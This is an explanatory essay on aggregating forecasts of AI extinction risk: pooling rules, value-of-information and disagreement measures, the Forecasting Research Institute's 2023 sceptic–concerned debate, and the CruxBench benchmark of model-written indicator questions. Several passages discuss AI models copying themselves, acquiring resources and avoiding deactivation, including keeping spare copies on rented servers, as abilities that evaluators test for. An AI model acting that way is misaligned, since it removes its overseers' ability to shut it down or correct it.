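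The real diagram is less extreme, but its numbers are also inconsistent. For CX30, the multiplier of 1.9 raises the experts' forecast from 17% to 32% if the event happens. The lowest multiplier in the diagram is 0.6, so the forecast must be at least 10% if the event does not happen. The experts who rated the question gave the event a 37% chance on average. Weighted by that probability, the two forecasts average at least 18%, when they should average the original 17%.

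McCaslin and colleagues warn in a footnote that the diagram's probabilities do not yield their reported scores. If we keep the 17%, 37% and 32% and calculate the remaining forecast using the law of total probability, CX30 scores about 10% of maximum VOI, compared with an average of 1.26% across the experts' own scores.

The reader who asked the Forecasting Research Institute about the experts' apparent alarm took the diagram at face value. Part of the answer may be that neither of the two probabilities was any individual expert's forecast.

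### Where the scenario survey's higher risk came from

In the survey of 16 scenarios, the researchers averaged the seven superforecasters' probabilities for each scenario, and separately averaged their forecasts of U in that scenario. They then multiplied each pair of averages and added the products to get a group P(U) of 0.94%.

This procedure cannot produce an impossible tree, because P(U) is calculated from the branches, not averaged separately. But it can change P(U) when nobody has changed their mind. Ana and Ben's answers make a tree with two scenarios, c and not c. The procedure gives them a joint P(U) of 0.59%, although each of them says 0.1%. It also has c multiplying the risk by 8.6, compared with 3.4 in the coherent pool.

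Something of this kind may have happened in the survey. Two people's revised forecasts account for only 0.5 percentage points of the rise from 0.25% to 0.94%. One of the original eight did not take part, but even if that person had forecast zero, the other seven would have averaged only 0.29% before the revisions and 0.79% after them.

At least 0.15 percentage points of the 0.94% therefore come from another source. Separate averaging is the obvious candidate, but the published averages don't prove it, because some respondents' scenario answers may have implied a higher total than the forecast they stated. An analyst could check this by adding up each respondent's own 16 products, averaging the seven totals and comparing the result with 0.94%.

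Multiplying separate averages can also understate the total risk if the people who thought the worst scenarios most likely also thought them most deadly. Without the individual answers, a reader cannot tell whether the tree's other numbers are too high or too low.

### Updates that cancel and links that nobody sees

Even a coherent pool can misrepresent what its members find informative. Suppose c is the absence of aligned AGI in 2070, and Cleo and Dan both assign 50% to c and 10% to U. Cleo thinks c would mean people had built AGI they could not trust, so she would raise her probability of U to 18% if c happened and lower it to 2% if it did not. Dan thinks c would mean nobody had built AGI, so he would do the reverse.

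Each of them scores the question at 12% of maximum VOI. But the pooled forecast is 10% whatever the answer, so the question's pooled score is zero. On the real version of this question, CX70, a yes would raise the experts' forecasts on average and lower the superforecasters', so merging the two groups would have hidden part of each group's update.

Some judgements also cancel out within groups. The seven superforecasters other than the outlier had an average relative risk of about 1 on CX30, which would normally mean no change in the forecast, even though one of them would have lowered it and three would have raised it.

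Pooling can also create a link between c and U that no member believes in. Suppose Eve gives c an 80% chance and U a 20% chance, and Finn gives c 20% and U 0.1%. Both think the two are unrelated, so neither would change their forecast of U after learning about c. For Eve, the probability of "U and c" is 16%, and for Finn it is 0.02%. The pooled numbers are:

P(c) = 50%

P(U) = 10.05%

P(U and c) = 8.01%

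P(U|c) = 8.01% ÷ 50% = 16.02%

The pooled forecast rises by a factor of 1.6 if c happens and falls to 4.1% if it does not. The question therefore scores 6.4% of the pool's maximum VOI, although both members give it a VOI of zero. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) credits Laddaga (1977) and Lehrer and Wagner (1983) with the objection that averaging probabilities does not preserve independence.

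The link comes from the disagreement between Eve and Finn. If c happens, Eve will have predicted it better than Finn, so someone who had trusted them equally should then give Eve 80% of the weight. Eve is also the one worried about extinction. Learning which of them is right would provide 0.104 bits about U before c resolves and 0.074 bits on average afterwards. The difference, 0.030 bits, equals the pool's VOI.

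That counts as real information only if predicting c correctly is a sign of being right about extinction. It might be if both forecasts came from the same view of how AI will develop. But the arithmetic would be the same if c were the result of the 2030 World Series, and predicting that correctly would not be such a sign.

This would matter in a tree that combined the superforecasters with the experts. The superforecasters gave CX30 a 16% chance and U a 0.25% chance, and the experts gave them 37% and 16.8%. Even if nobody in either group thought that CX30 had any bearing on extinction, an equal-weight pool of these averages would show the risk rising by a factor of 1.4 if CX30 happened.

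The pooled forecast's score can therefore be higher or lower than the average of the members' scores. A researcher can use the average score to estimate how much of a typical member's uncertainty the answer should remove. The pooled forecast's score is for an outsider who trusts every member equally and has no opinion of their own.

### Why no averaging rule keeps everything

Statisticians and philosophers worked out much of the theory behind these problems in the 1970s and 1980s. Linear pooling takes a weighted or unweighted average of people's probabilities for each combination of events. It preserves marginals, which are the probabilities of single events. Pooling all four combinations of c and U and then adding the two that contain U gives the same number as averaging everyone's P(U).

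*Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* cites McConway (1981) and Wagner (1982) for the theorem that, with at least three possible outcomes, linear pooling is the only rule that meets three conditions. The rule must always turn coherent forecasts into a coherent group forecast, the group's probability for any event must depend only on the members' probabilities for that event, and if all members hold exactly the same forecasts, the group must hold them too. The theorem applies even to a tree with one indicator question, which has four possible outcomes.

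Linear pooling gives different results depending on whether people update before or after averaging, as Dalkey pointed out in 1975. If Ana and Ben each update on learning that c has happened and then average their new forecasts, they get 5.05%. If they average first and then update the pooled forecast, they get 0.34%, about a fifteenth as much.

*(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) shows that linear pooling and updating give the same result in either order when everyone agrees on the probability of the event that occurs, because everyone's weight then stays equal after the update. A researcher can therefore safely average P(U|c) if all the forecasters agree on P(c), though averaging their relative risks can still mislead, as the example of the two experts showed. The forecasters did not agree on CX30, where one superforecaster said 0.5% and the rest averaged 18%.

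Geometric pooling handles updating better, because the group gets the same result whether it updates before or after pooling. To pool two people's forecasts, a researcher multiplies their probabilities for each combination of events, takes the square root, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. For a single yes-or-no event, this means taking the geometric mean of their odds. The pooled ratio between any two outcomes depends only on each person's ratio between them. Learning that c happened removes the outcomes without c but doesn't change the ratios among the rest, so the order of updating and pooling doesn't matter.

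Albert Madansky called a group "externally Bayesian" if it meets a broader version of this condition. According to the summary of RAND's *Externally Bayesian Groups*, the group's decisions should look to an outsider like those of one Bayesian, a person who updates by the rules of probability. In the usual formal version, the group must get the same result whether it pools its judgements before or after updating on any evidence whose strength everyone agrees on, including evidence that makes some outcomes less likely without ruling them out.

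Geometric pooling, also called logarithmic pooling, is externally Bayesian if the members' weights add up to one. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) reports a theorem that no other rule is externally Bayesian if the pooled value for each outcome depends only on that outcome and the members' probabilities for it. According to a review of Christian Genest and colleagues' paper *Aggregating opinions through logarithmic pooling*, Genest, McConway and Schervish later derived a general form for externally Bayesian rules.

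The table compares the methods for Ana and Ben.

| | Ana | Ben | Columns averaged | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(c) | 0.5% | 20% | 10.25% | 10.25% | 3.28% |
| P(U given c) | 10% | 0.1% | 5.05% | 0.34% | 1.04% |
| P(U) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.103% |
| P(U and c) | 0.05% | 0.02% | 0.52% | 0.035% | 0.034% |
| Relative risk | 100 | 1 | 50.5 | 3.4 | 10.1 |
| Percent of maximum VOI | 25% | 0% | Impossible | 2.8% | 6.7% |

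The geometric pool changes P(U) to 0.103%, although Ana and Ben agreed on 0.1%. It also gives a P(c) of 3.28% if the researcher pools all four combinations of c and U, but 3.42% if the researcher pools only their answers about c. Adding a question to a tree can therefore change the group's probabilities for the questions already in it, though the differences are small here.

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) cites O'Hagan and colleagues for the result that no pooling formula can both be externally Bayesian and preserve marginals, except the trivial one that copies one person and ignores everyone else. It also reports that Lindley, and Genest and Zidek, objected that a pooled distribution is not any individual's belief, so there is no reason to insist that it behave like one.

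That objection has some force if the pool is only a summary of opinion, but less if someone uses it as a forecast. A policymaker who takes 0.1% from one part of a tree and 5.05% from another will act on both numbers, so they need to be consistent.

Preserving marginals is not obviously worth much either. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) describes a Mr X who wants to know whether Richard Nixon's legal residence is in New Jersey or California. He asks two political scientists for their probabilities of four combinations: each state, with Nixon either an extraterrestrial or not. If one political scientist's answers show that he takes the extraterrestrial possibility seriously, Mr X should ignore him. A rule that uses only their probabilities for New Jersey and California would discard that evidence. How a forecaster connects c with U may likewise show how far to trust their P(U),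 and linear pooling with fixed weights doesn't use that information.

The choice of rule also depends on whether forecasters have the same information. *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) draws on work by Dietrich and List, who found that geometric pooling suits shared information, while multiplicative pooling, which in effect adds up each person's evidence, suits separate information. Suppose two forecasters start from a base rate of 1%, and each sees evidence that doubles the odds, so both now say about 2%. The group forecast should also be about 2% if they saw the same evidence, but about 4% if each saw something different. The superforecasters had read and debated much of the same material about AI, so multiplicative pooling would probably count that evidence several times.

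### Better ways to report a group

The simplest way to fix the published trees is to pool the joint probabilities. For each scenario, a researcher multiplies the probability each person gives the scenario by that person's forecast of U in it, averages the products, and divides by the average probability of the scenario. The surveys already collected the necessary data. The result is coherent and preserves the group's average P(U). However, this method gives less weight to warnings from people who think an event is unlikely, lets opposite updates cancel out, and can show a link between an event and U that no forecaster believes in.

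A geometric pool gives Ana more influence, as the table shows, and does not create links between events that every member thinks are unrelated. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* also finds that it always produces a coherent result, even from incoherent probabilities, which helps when people answer carelessly. But if anyone gives an outcome a probability of exactly zero, the group's probability is also zero. This is a serious weakness in a survey about extinction, where some people round very small numbers down to zero.

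Dietrich and List (2013) propose a compromise in which the group first pools its probabilities for "basic" events and then lets them constrain the probabilities of everything else, but someone has to decide which events are basic. The scenario survey similarly took the branches as given and calculated P(U) from them, which produced a higher P(U) than the members' own forecasts can account for. A researcher who started from P(U) instead would have to adjust the branches to match it.

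For ranking questions, it is better to average people's scores than their probabilities, as McCaslin and colleagues did. Each score comes from one person's coherent probabilities, so opposite updates do not cancel and nobody's P(c) is combined with somebody else's P(U|c). Ana and Ben's average score is 12.5%, compared with 2.8% for the linear pool. But the average score does not show whether a yes is good or bad news, and nobody can turn it back into a tree. One person with a very high score can also put a question at the top of the list.

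Reporting factions separately prevents some of the worst results. The researchers kept the superforecasters and the experts apart, which avoided the artificial link that merging them would have created on CX30. This separation did not solve the problem within each group, since the impossible 13.4 came entirely from superforecasters' answers. Splitting the superforecasters further would leave the outlier as the only member of its faction. If researchers define factions after seeing the answers, they can find one to explain almost any pattern.

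Individual trees lose none of this information, but they are hard to read. Seven people's trees with 31 numbers each contain 217 numbers in total, and a policymaker who wants one forecast still has to decide whom to believe. The problem is much smaller for a single question, where eight people's P(c), P(U|c) and P(U) fit in a table of 24 numbers. McCaslin and colleagues gave the outlier's complete answers for CX30 in a footnote, which is enough to show that the average of 13.4 came from one person's hundredfold update.

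## Which questions would narrow a disagreement

Reporting worried and unworried forecasters' estimates separately shows their disagreement, but not which events might reduce it. VOI cannot show this either, because it measures how much one person expects their own estimate to change, without accounting for anyone else's.

Suppose Gina puts U at 20% and Hugo puts it at 2%, and both give c a 50% chance. If c happened, Gina would rise to 38% and Hugo to 3.8%. If it did not, they would drop to 2% and 0.2%. Both would learn a lot, since the question scores 24% of maximum VOI for Gina and 10% for Hugo. But the gap between them, which is 18 percentage points now, would be equally likely to become 34.2 points or 1.8 points, so the expected gap is still 18 points.

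### Measuring disagreement

The value of discrimination (VOD) is the present disagreement between two people minus the disagreement to expect after c resolves. The Forecasting Research Institute used it to study a two-month debate between people who were worried about AI and people who were much less so. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025), in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, described the study in the journal *Risk Analysis*. The definition of VOD comes from an earlier and longer report, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues' *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*:

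VOD = D(now) − [q × D(if c) + (1 − q) × D(if not c)]

D is the disagreement between the two people's forecasts of U, which we can call a and b. It is the sum of the Kullback-Leibler divergences in both directions, and for a yes-or-no outcome it simplifies to the gap between the forecasts times the gap between their log odds:

D = KL(a ‖ b) + KL(b ‖ a) = (a − b) × log₂[odds(a) ÷ odds(b)]

Each divergence is the expected gain in log score from adopting the other person's forecast, if the other person is right. The remaining term, q, is a pooled probability of c, calculated by taking the geometric mean of the two people's odds and converting it back to a probability. The two people should disagree less once c resolves if VOD is positive, and more if it is negative. Dividing VOD by D(now) gives a percentage, which reaches 100% if the answer would end the disagreement.

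For Gina and Hugo, D is 0.65 bits now and would become 1.35 or 0.06 bits, an average of 0.71. The VOD is −0.06 bits, or −9%. It could not have been positive, because Gina and Hugo give c the same probability. Each person's two conditional forecasts average to their present forecast, so if both people use the same P(c), the average gap between their forecasts can't be smaller than the present gap. Average D can't be smaller than present D either, because the average of two divergences is never less than the divergence between the averaged forecasts. A question can therefore be expected to narrow a disagreement only if the two people disagree about how likely c is.

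Rosenberg and colleagues give an example in which Alice thinks AGI is 99% likely and Bob thinks it is 1% likely. Both would put the chance of disaster at 60% if AGI arrived. Without AGI, Alice would still say 60%, but Bob would say 0.4%, so their current forecasts of disaster are 60% and 1%. Their disagreement would disappear if AGI arrived and grow slightly if it didn't. Their pooled probability of AGI is 50%, and learning whether it arrives would reduce their disagreement by about 40% in expectation.

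### A two-month debate

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that the 2022 tournament had hardly changed either side's views. Critics suspected that many participants had never heard a strong case for concern, so the institute recruited a smaller, more committed group for April and May 2023.

The 11 sceptics came from the tournament, where all had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% and had given good reasons for their forecasts. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The researchers looked for 11 concerned participants first through recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and then through a wider search. They chose AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject.

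The sceptics read a series of essays on why this century may be decisive for humanity, and most also questioned AI risk experts in three seminars. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for questions whose answers might change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

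They forecast existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, which is broader in practice than U. It includes extinction and also a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The calculations below use U to mean this broader outcome.

The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited the response of governments and the public. GPT-4 had just come out, and AI risk was suddenly getting political attention. One of the three halved a 60% forecast, partly for this reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

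### One point out of twenty

The participants and researchers produced about 250 ideas for questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of the 33 most promising, and about an hour on each of four.

One question stood out for narrowing disagreement: would ARC Evals or a similar project conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan effectively how to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation outside a controlled setting? ARC Evals, now called METR, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. This autonomy question was the best one for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, counting its ten-minute and one-hour versions together.

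On the one-hour version, the pair with the median percentage of disagreement removed was Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, a concerned participant (both names are aliases).

| | Blake | Yael | Gap | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(c) | 15% | 31.5% | | |
| P(U) now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points | 1.64 bits |
| P(U given c) | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points | 2.31 bits |
| P(U given not c) | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points | 1.33 bits |

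Their pooled probability of c is 22.2%, so

VOD = 1.637 − (0.222 × 2.312 + 0.778 × 1.332) = 0.088 bits

That is 5.35% of their present disagreement. Weighted the same way, the gap averages 21.7 percentage points, one point less than today. (Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.48 because they apply the 5.35% reduction in D to the gap in points.) This is the basis for their finding that one of the best questions would close about one point of a roughly 20-point gap.

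If the evaluators found these abilities, the gap between Blake and Yael would widen by nearly eight points, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly more. If the evaluators did not find them, the gap would narrow, because years of progress without these abilities would reassure Yael. That answer cannot come before the end of 2030.

The size of the narrowing also depends on whose probability of c is used. Changing from a person's own P(c) to the pooled q changes that person's expected forecast by

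[q − P(c)] × [P(U|c) − P(U|not c)]

For Yael this is (0.222 − 0.315) × 11.1 points, or −1.0 points, and for Blake it is almost zero. The entire one-point narrowing therefore arises because q is lower than Yael's own probability. Using Yael's probability, the gap should on average stay the same, and using Blake's, it should narrow by 1.8 points. The published figure is for an outsider who gives Yael's and Blake's opinions about c equal weight.

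The same question would narrow the disagreement more for a pair who differed more about c. Flint, a sceptic who put the risk at 1.1%, gave c a 1% chance, and Riley, a concerned participant who put the risk at 30%, gave it 55%. The question would remove 23% of their disagreement, or about five points of a 29-point gap.

Another question would push the camps further apart. It asked whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say by 2030 that their estimate of existential catastrophe had halved. Riley gave this a 20% chance, and would drop from 30% to 15% if it happened and rise to 33.75% if it did not. Claire, a sceptic, gave it a 1% chance and would keep a forecast of one in a billion either way. Their pooled probability is only 4.8%, so the likely result is a no that leaves Riley more worried. D rises from 8.60 bits to an expected 9.49, a VOD of −0.89 bits, or −10.3%.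 (The only sceptic with so low a forecast later corrected it, as a typing error, to one in a million, which would make the score −10.8%.)

Sceptics this close to zero can hardly move in percentage points, so the result depends mainly on the concerned person. If that person thinks c is likelier than the sceptic does, the pooled probability of c is lower than the concerned person's own. The question therefore tends to narrow the gap if the concerned person would find c alarming, and to widen it if they would find c reassuring.

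### What each camp wanted to know

The table gives each camp's median percent of maximum VOI, and the median VOD over all pairs as a percentage of present disagreement. All the questions resolve by 2030 except the one on growth, which resolves in 2070.

| Question | Concerned, VOI | Sceptics, VOI | VOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers halve their estimates | 2.43% | 0.00% | −10.33% |
| Major powers at war for a year | 2.04% | 0.00% | 2.11% |
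| Most careful thinkers accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 1.51% | 0.01% | −1.95% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% | 5.35% |
| Median superforecaster puts the AI risk at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% | 0.57% |
| US adopts at least four of 12 proposed AI policies | 0.40% | 0.01% | −7.10% |
| Computing needed for a leading result falls 100-fold in a month | 0.06% | 0.00% | 1.43% |
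| Superforecasters expect technology that could cause extinction | 0.00% | 0.45% | 0.00% |
| World output exceeds its past record by 15% in a year | 8.93% | 0.02% | −5.34% |

For each camp, the most informative question for 2030 was whether people who reason like its members would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues found no other overlap between the camps' top questions when ranked by raw value of information (VOI). When ranked by percent of maximum VOI, the autonomy question comes second for the sceptics, so the camps' interests were not entirely separate. Six questions had no value for the median person in either camp. They included whether the US economy would grow by 4% a year and whether the government would require testing of AI systems before release.

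These medians don't show how much individuals differed. When each participant's best question is counted, the median score was 5.3% of maximum VOI in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics. The rankings are also based on at most 11 people in each group. When the researchers redrew the groups at random, the alignment researchers question stayed near the top for the concerned group, but the order of most of the sceptics' questions looked like noise. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* repository contains the forecasts and code, so anyone can recalculate the scores.

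Most of the questions run until 2030, but one already seems to have been answered. It was whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the Millennium Prize problems. In November 2026, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both the Hilbert and Millennium lists. For the answer to count as yes, a panel of experts must also agree that AI supplied the key pieces of the proof. In 2023, the median concerned participant gave a yes a 10% chance and the median sceptic gave it 20%. The participants' own forecasts implied that neither group would learn much from the answer and that their disagreement about extinction would barely change. The question scored 0.29% of maximum VOI for the concerned group and zero for the sceptics, with a VOD of −1.6%.

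The autonomy question stays open until the end of 2030 unless evaluators find all three abilities sooner. People may still argue over what counts as having each ability. For example, keeping spare copies on rented servers might count as avoiding deactivation, or a model might have to break into secure computing centres, which is much harder. One sceptic objected that a model could have all three abilities in a very weak form.

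### Why the camps stayed apart

Misunderstanding does not seem to be the main reason for the disagreement. At the end of the project, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and each camp's account of the other's arguments largely matched what the other camp said. Some participants still complained that the other camp had misunderstood them, and people can list an argument without appreciating its strength. But the explanation critics offered for the tournament fits this study poorly.

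Poor questions probably explain part of the result. Both camps thought it mattered whether AI systems with different goals would all tend to seek resources and resist shutdown. Yet a question on whether researchers would publish four peer-reviewed examples of this scored zero with the median person in both camps, partly because some thought such examples would be easy to produce. The autonomy question was similar but scored much higher, so the wording of the first question had failed to capture something people cared about. The researchers also asked about each event separately. Several answers together might narrow the disagreement much more than any one of them, but nobody can calculate their combined effect without forecasts for combinations of events.

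Perhaps no event before 2030 could settle the disagreement, because it is mainly about timing. Both groups expected AI to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% among the concerned and 90% among the sceptics. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still need people, slow progress in robotics, and possibly a decision not to deploy powerful AI widely.

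The researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, or very low human well-being.

| When a bad outcome occurs | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The last row implies that the concerned group put the chance of a bad outcome at 40% and the sceptics put it at 30%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) called the sceptics' long-run concern striking. The figures suggest that many sceptics regard AI as dangerous but slow. However, the researchers broadened the outcome as well as lengthening the period, so the longer period alone does not explain the agreement. The sceptics' medians for the three periods also add up to 39.6%, not 30%, which shows that medians taken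 across different people need not be consistent with one another. The two groups still disagreed widely about this century. The concerned group's median for AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100 was 12%, and the sceptics' was about 0.02%.

Later events might not settle the dispute either. The question about explosive economic growth by 2070 was the concerned group's most informative, and the camps' median probabilities for it were 43% and 2%. It still had a negative VOD, because participants disagreed about what growth would mean for the risk. Across both camps, ten thought it would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it, and four expected no change. Some saw growth as proof that people could control powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was coming. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on debates about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, separates factual premises from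 causal, definitional and moral ones. This causal dispute would remain even after the growth figures were known.

A deeper explanation is that the two groups started from different assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that extinction requires many things to go wrong, and multiplied the chances of each step to reach a small number. The concerned group tended to assume that survival requires many things to go right, and multiplied those chances instead. The sceptics also gave less weight to long theoretical arguments. For example, both groups put a 5% chance on a widely accepted theoretical solution to alignment by 2030, but such a solution would lower the concerned group's median forecast to 2% and leave the sceptics' median unchanged. This explanation fits the results well, but Rosenberg and colleagues drew it from participants' comments and did not test it. They suggest running a similar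 debate on another subject to see whether the same division appears.

The evidence for social pressure is weaker. Each camp expected to learn most from its own kind of expert, which might mean that people follow their peers. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants would take a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of new evidence. One sceptic doubled a forecast because most other people's were higher, but called this the wisdom of crowds, which could reflect trust in the group's judgment as well as conformity. The study could not separate these two motives. Researchers could do so by showing some participants only their peers' new forecasts and others only the reasons for them.

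## Testing the choice of questions against market prices

All the scores so far depend on people's own estimates of how an answer would change their forecasts. These estimates may be wrong, and nobody will know until the answer arrives. CruxBench, which Dai and colleagues released in September 2026, replaces them with changes in prices on Polymarket, an exchange where people bet on future events. A Polymarket contract pays one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it does not, so traders usually read a price of 40 cents as a 40% chance.

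### From a market to a score

Dai and colleagues started with 108,101 markets and kept 293. They removed markets on sport, cryptocurrency and weather, along with those that lasted less than 60 days or had little trading. For each remaining market, they picked a period of up to 30 days, starting no earlier than September 2025. The event people were betting on took the place of U.

Eight language models each proposed one indicator question per market. They saw the market's question and up to ten news articles from before the period, but could not search the web. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then searched news reports for the answer and when it became known. The researchers took the market's average price in the 24 hours before that time as the old forecast and the average in the next 24 hours as the new one, and calculated the KL divergence between them. Questions that Sonnet could not answer scored zero,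 so vague questions did not raise a model's score. People checked about 20 questions from each model by hand and agreed with the automatic answer and date 92.6% of the time.

The dates matter because a model with information about later events could use it to choose its question. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that later information can leak into such tests in many ways. The training data of all eight models ended before September 2025, as far as their developers' statements and release dates show. The articles came from a news archive with reliable publication dates, because ordinary web pages can change after the date they display.

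### Why one answer is enough on average

A resolved question reveals only one of its two possible updates. To calculate its VOI, a researcher would also need P(c) and the update that did not happen, and the market's price history contains neither. Averaging over many questions avoids the problem.

Suppose a market behaves like the forecaster in the earlier examples, with U at 4% and a 20% chance of c. The market will move by 0.0484 bits if the answer is yes, which happens 20% of the time, and by 0.0049 bits if the answer is no. The expected movement is therefore exactly the question's VOI of 0.0136 bits, and the average over 100 such markets would be close to that. The markets can differ from one another, because each observed movement equals its own question's VOI in expectation. The calculation also doesn't require knowing P(c), because yes answers will occur at the right rate if the market's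 probabilities are right.

The price movement in one market is not enough to calculate a question's VOI in this way, because VOI also depends on P(c). If the price rises from 4% to 10% after a yes, P(c) could have been anything up to 40%, the maximum consistent with those prices. The observed movement is 0.0484 bits whatever the value of P(c), but the question's VOI would be 0.0005 bits if P(c) was 1% and 0.055 bits, about a hundred times as much, if it was 40%.

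The average fall in entropy estimates the same quantity, but Dai and colleagues prefer divergence because it varies less by chance when updates are small. In their simulations, divergence was the steadier measure in 78 of 121 settings.

Both estimates require that prices do not drift predictably, so that the average new price equals the old one. In 2,088 pairs of prices from the benchmark, the average old and new prices were within one percentage point of each other at every price level. Prices that jump up or down from random noise would also pass this check, but every jump adds to the average divergence because divergence is never negative. The scores therefore mean little without a measure of how much prices move anyway.

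### What the eight models scored

For that measure, the researchers calculated the average score of a question that resolves at a random hour in the period. They also found the highest score a question could get in each period if the hour were chosen in hindsight.

| Source of the question | Average divergence, bits | 95% confidence interval | Average fall in entropy, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 | 0.009 to 0.023 | 0.017 |
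| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.014 | 0.007 to 0.020 | 0.011 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 | 0.007 to 0.019 | 0.009 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.012 | 0.003 to 0.020 | 0.014 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.012 | 0.005 to 0.018 | 0.007 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.010 | 0.005 to 0.016 | 0.009 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.010 | 0.005 to 0.015 | 0.010 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.009 | 0.005 to 0.013 | 0.011 |
| Random hour | 0.007 | 0.006 to 0.009 | 0.009 |
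| Best hour in hindsight | 0.129 | 0.100 to 0.157 | 0.199 |

The best model did about twice as well as random timing. Prices moved an average of 2.7 percentage points when its questions resolved, compared with 1.9 points at a random hour. The hindsight score is eight times higher still, but is not a realistic target because the largest movement in a month may come from noise or an unforeseeable event.

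Only the top three models did statistically significantly better than random timing, and the researchers did not correct for having tested eight. The confidence intervals of all eight models overlap. When the researchers used the fall in entropy instead, no model significantly beat random timing, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the eight, rose from last place to fourth. A single market also accounts for more than a quarter of GPT-5.4's 0.006-bit lead over random timing. The model scored 0.50 bits on that market, which added 0.0017 bits to its average.

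The overall trend is more convincing than the order of neighbouring models. Scores correlated at 0.90 with a general capability index that combines more than 50 other tests. That is only eight data points, but it suggests that better models will choose better questions. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all released newer models since, so 0.016 bits is not the current limit. The same test would not be fair for newer models if their training data include the period it covers. Dai and colleagues leave a version with live markets to future work.

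A second experiment tested whether the answers to the indicator questions would help other forecasters. Three other language models forecast each market's outcome, first without help and then after learning one indicator question and its eventual answer. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. Learning the answers to Claude Opus 4.6's questions improved the models' average score from 0.198 to 0.176. Real forecasters would not have had those answers at the time, so this measures how useful the answers were, not how well anyone could have forecast in practice.

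Questions from all eight models improved the Brier score, but a high score in bits did not guarantee a large improvement. GPT-5.4 came third on the benchmark, yet its questions helped only modestly. Many of its high-scoring questions were about public announcements or statements of intent, which can move a price without revealing much about the final outcome.

The link between answers and outcomes was also weak across the whole benchmark. Indicator questions resolved yes in 32.4% of the markets where the main event happened and in 29.5% of those where it did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This comparison somewhat understates the link, because a yes to some questions suggests that the main event will not happen, and these questions offset those where a yes suggests that it will. For the top three models the difference was 11 to 12 percentage points, but no single model's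 difference was statistically significant.

### Lessons for wording

In the Louvre jewels market, a question about an arrest scored 0.135 bits, while one that also required a charge scored 0.002. It seems that when several events are likely to follow one another, a question writer should choose the first one that will change people's forecasts. Five of the eight models asked about an arrest or something similar. The two lowest-scoring questions, at 0.0002 bits each, asked whether a jewel would be recovered or offered for sale, and neither happened in the period.

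But the score exaggerates the difference between the first two questions. When the models wrote them, a few days before the arrests, both were about to resolve yes, and either answer would have been important news. CruxBench measures the update from the day before an answer, while an interviewee estimates the update from today's forecast. The real disadvantage of "arrested and charged" was that it resolved four days later, and it might have scored nearly as high as "arrested" if CruxBench had measured from the day the questions were written.

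Such a short delay would hardly matter in a warning about AI, but a longer one could. CX50, the superforecasters' top question about a million deaths from AI, cannot resolve yes until a panel has judged the world's response, up to two years afterwards. Most people would have changed their forecasts long before the panel reported, so a price-based test would probably give CX50 a low score, even if the superforecasters were right about how much they would learn from knowing its answer today.

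A question can also score highly even if its answer is uninformative. One market was on whether NewJeans, a South Korean pop group in a dispute with its label, would perform again in 2025. GPT-5.4's question was whether the group or the label would announce talks on restarting the group's activities. Llama 3.3's was whether the group would make any public statement about its plans. The group announced its return on 12 November, the price jumped, and both questions scored 0.50 bits. But the answer to Llama's question would also have been yes if the group had announced that it was finished. Traders reacted to the content of the announcement, while the score for Llama's question included the whole price move. A question writer can avoid this problem by checking that every event that counts as a yes would move the forecast in the same direction.

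Questions that ask for too much also score poorly. Those on whether the group would announce concert dates or new public activities scored 0.0007 bits, because neither happened before the deadline. Of all the questions, 64.2% resolved no, often because the deadline passed. Traders lower their estimates a little each day as a deadline approaches, so the final resolution adds little information. The 48-hour measurement therefore misses most of the information in a no that emerges gradually. This would be a serious gap for extinction risk, where much of a question's value may come from the reassurance of years passing without the event. The autonomy question, for example, would narrow the gap between Blake and Yael only by resolving no at the end of 2030.

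### How far the method carries over to extinction

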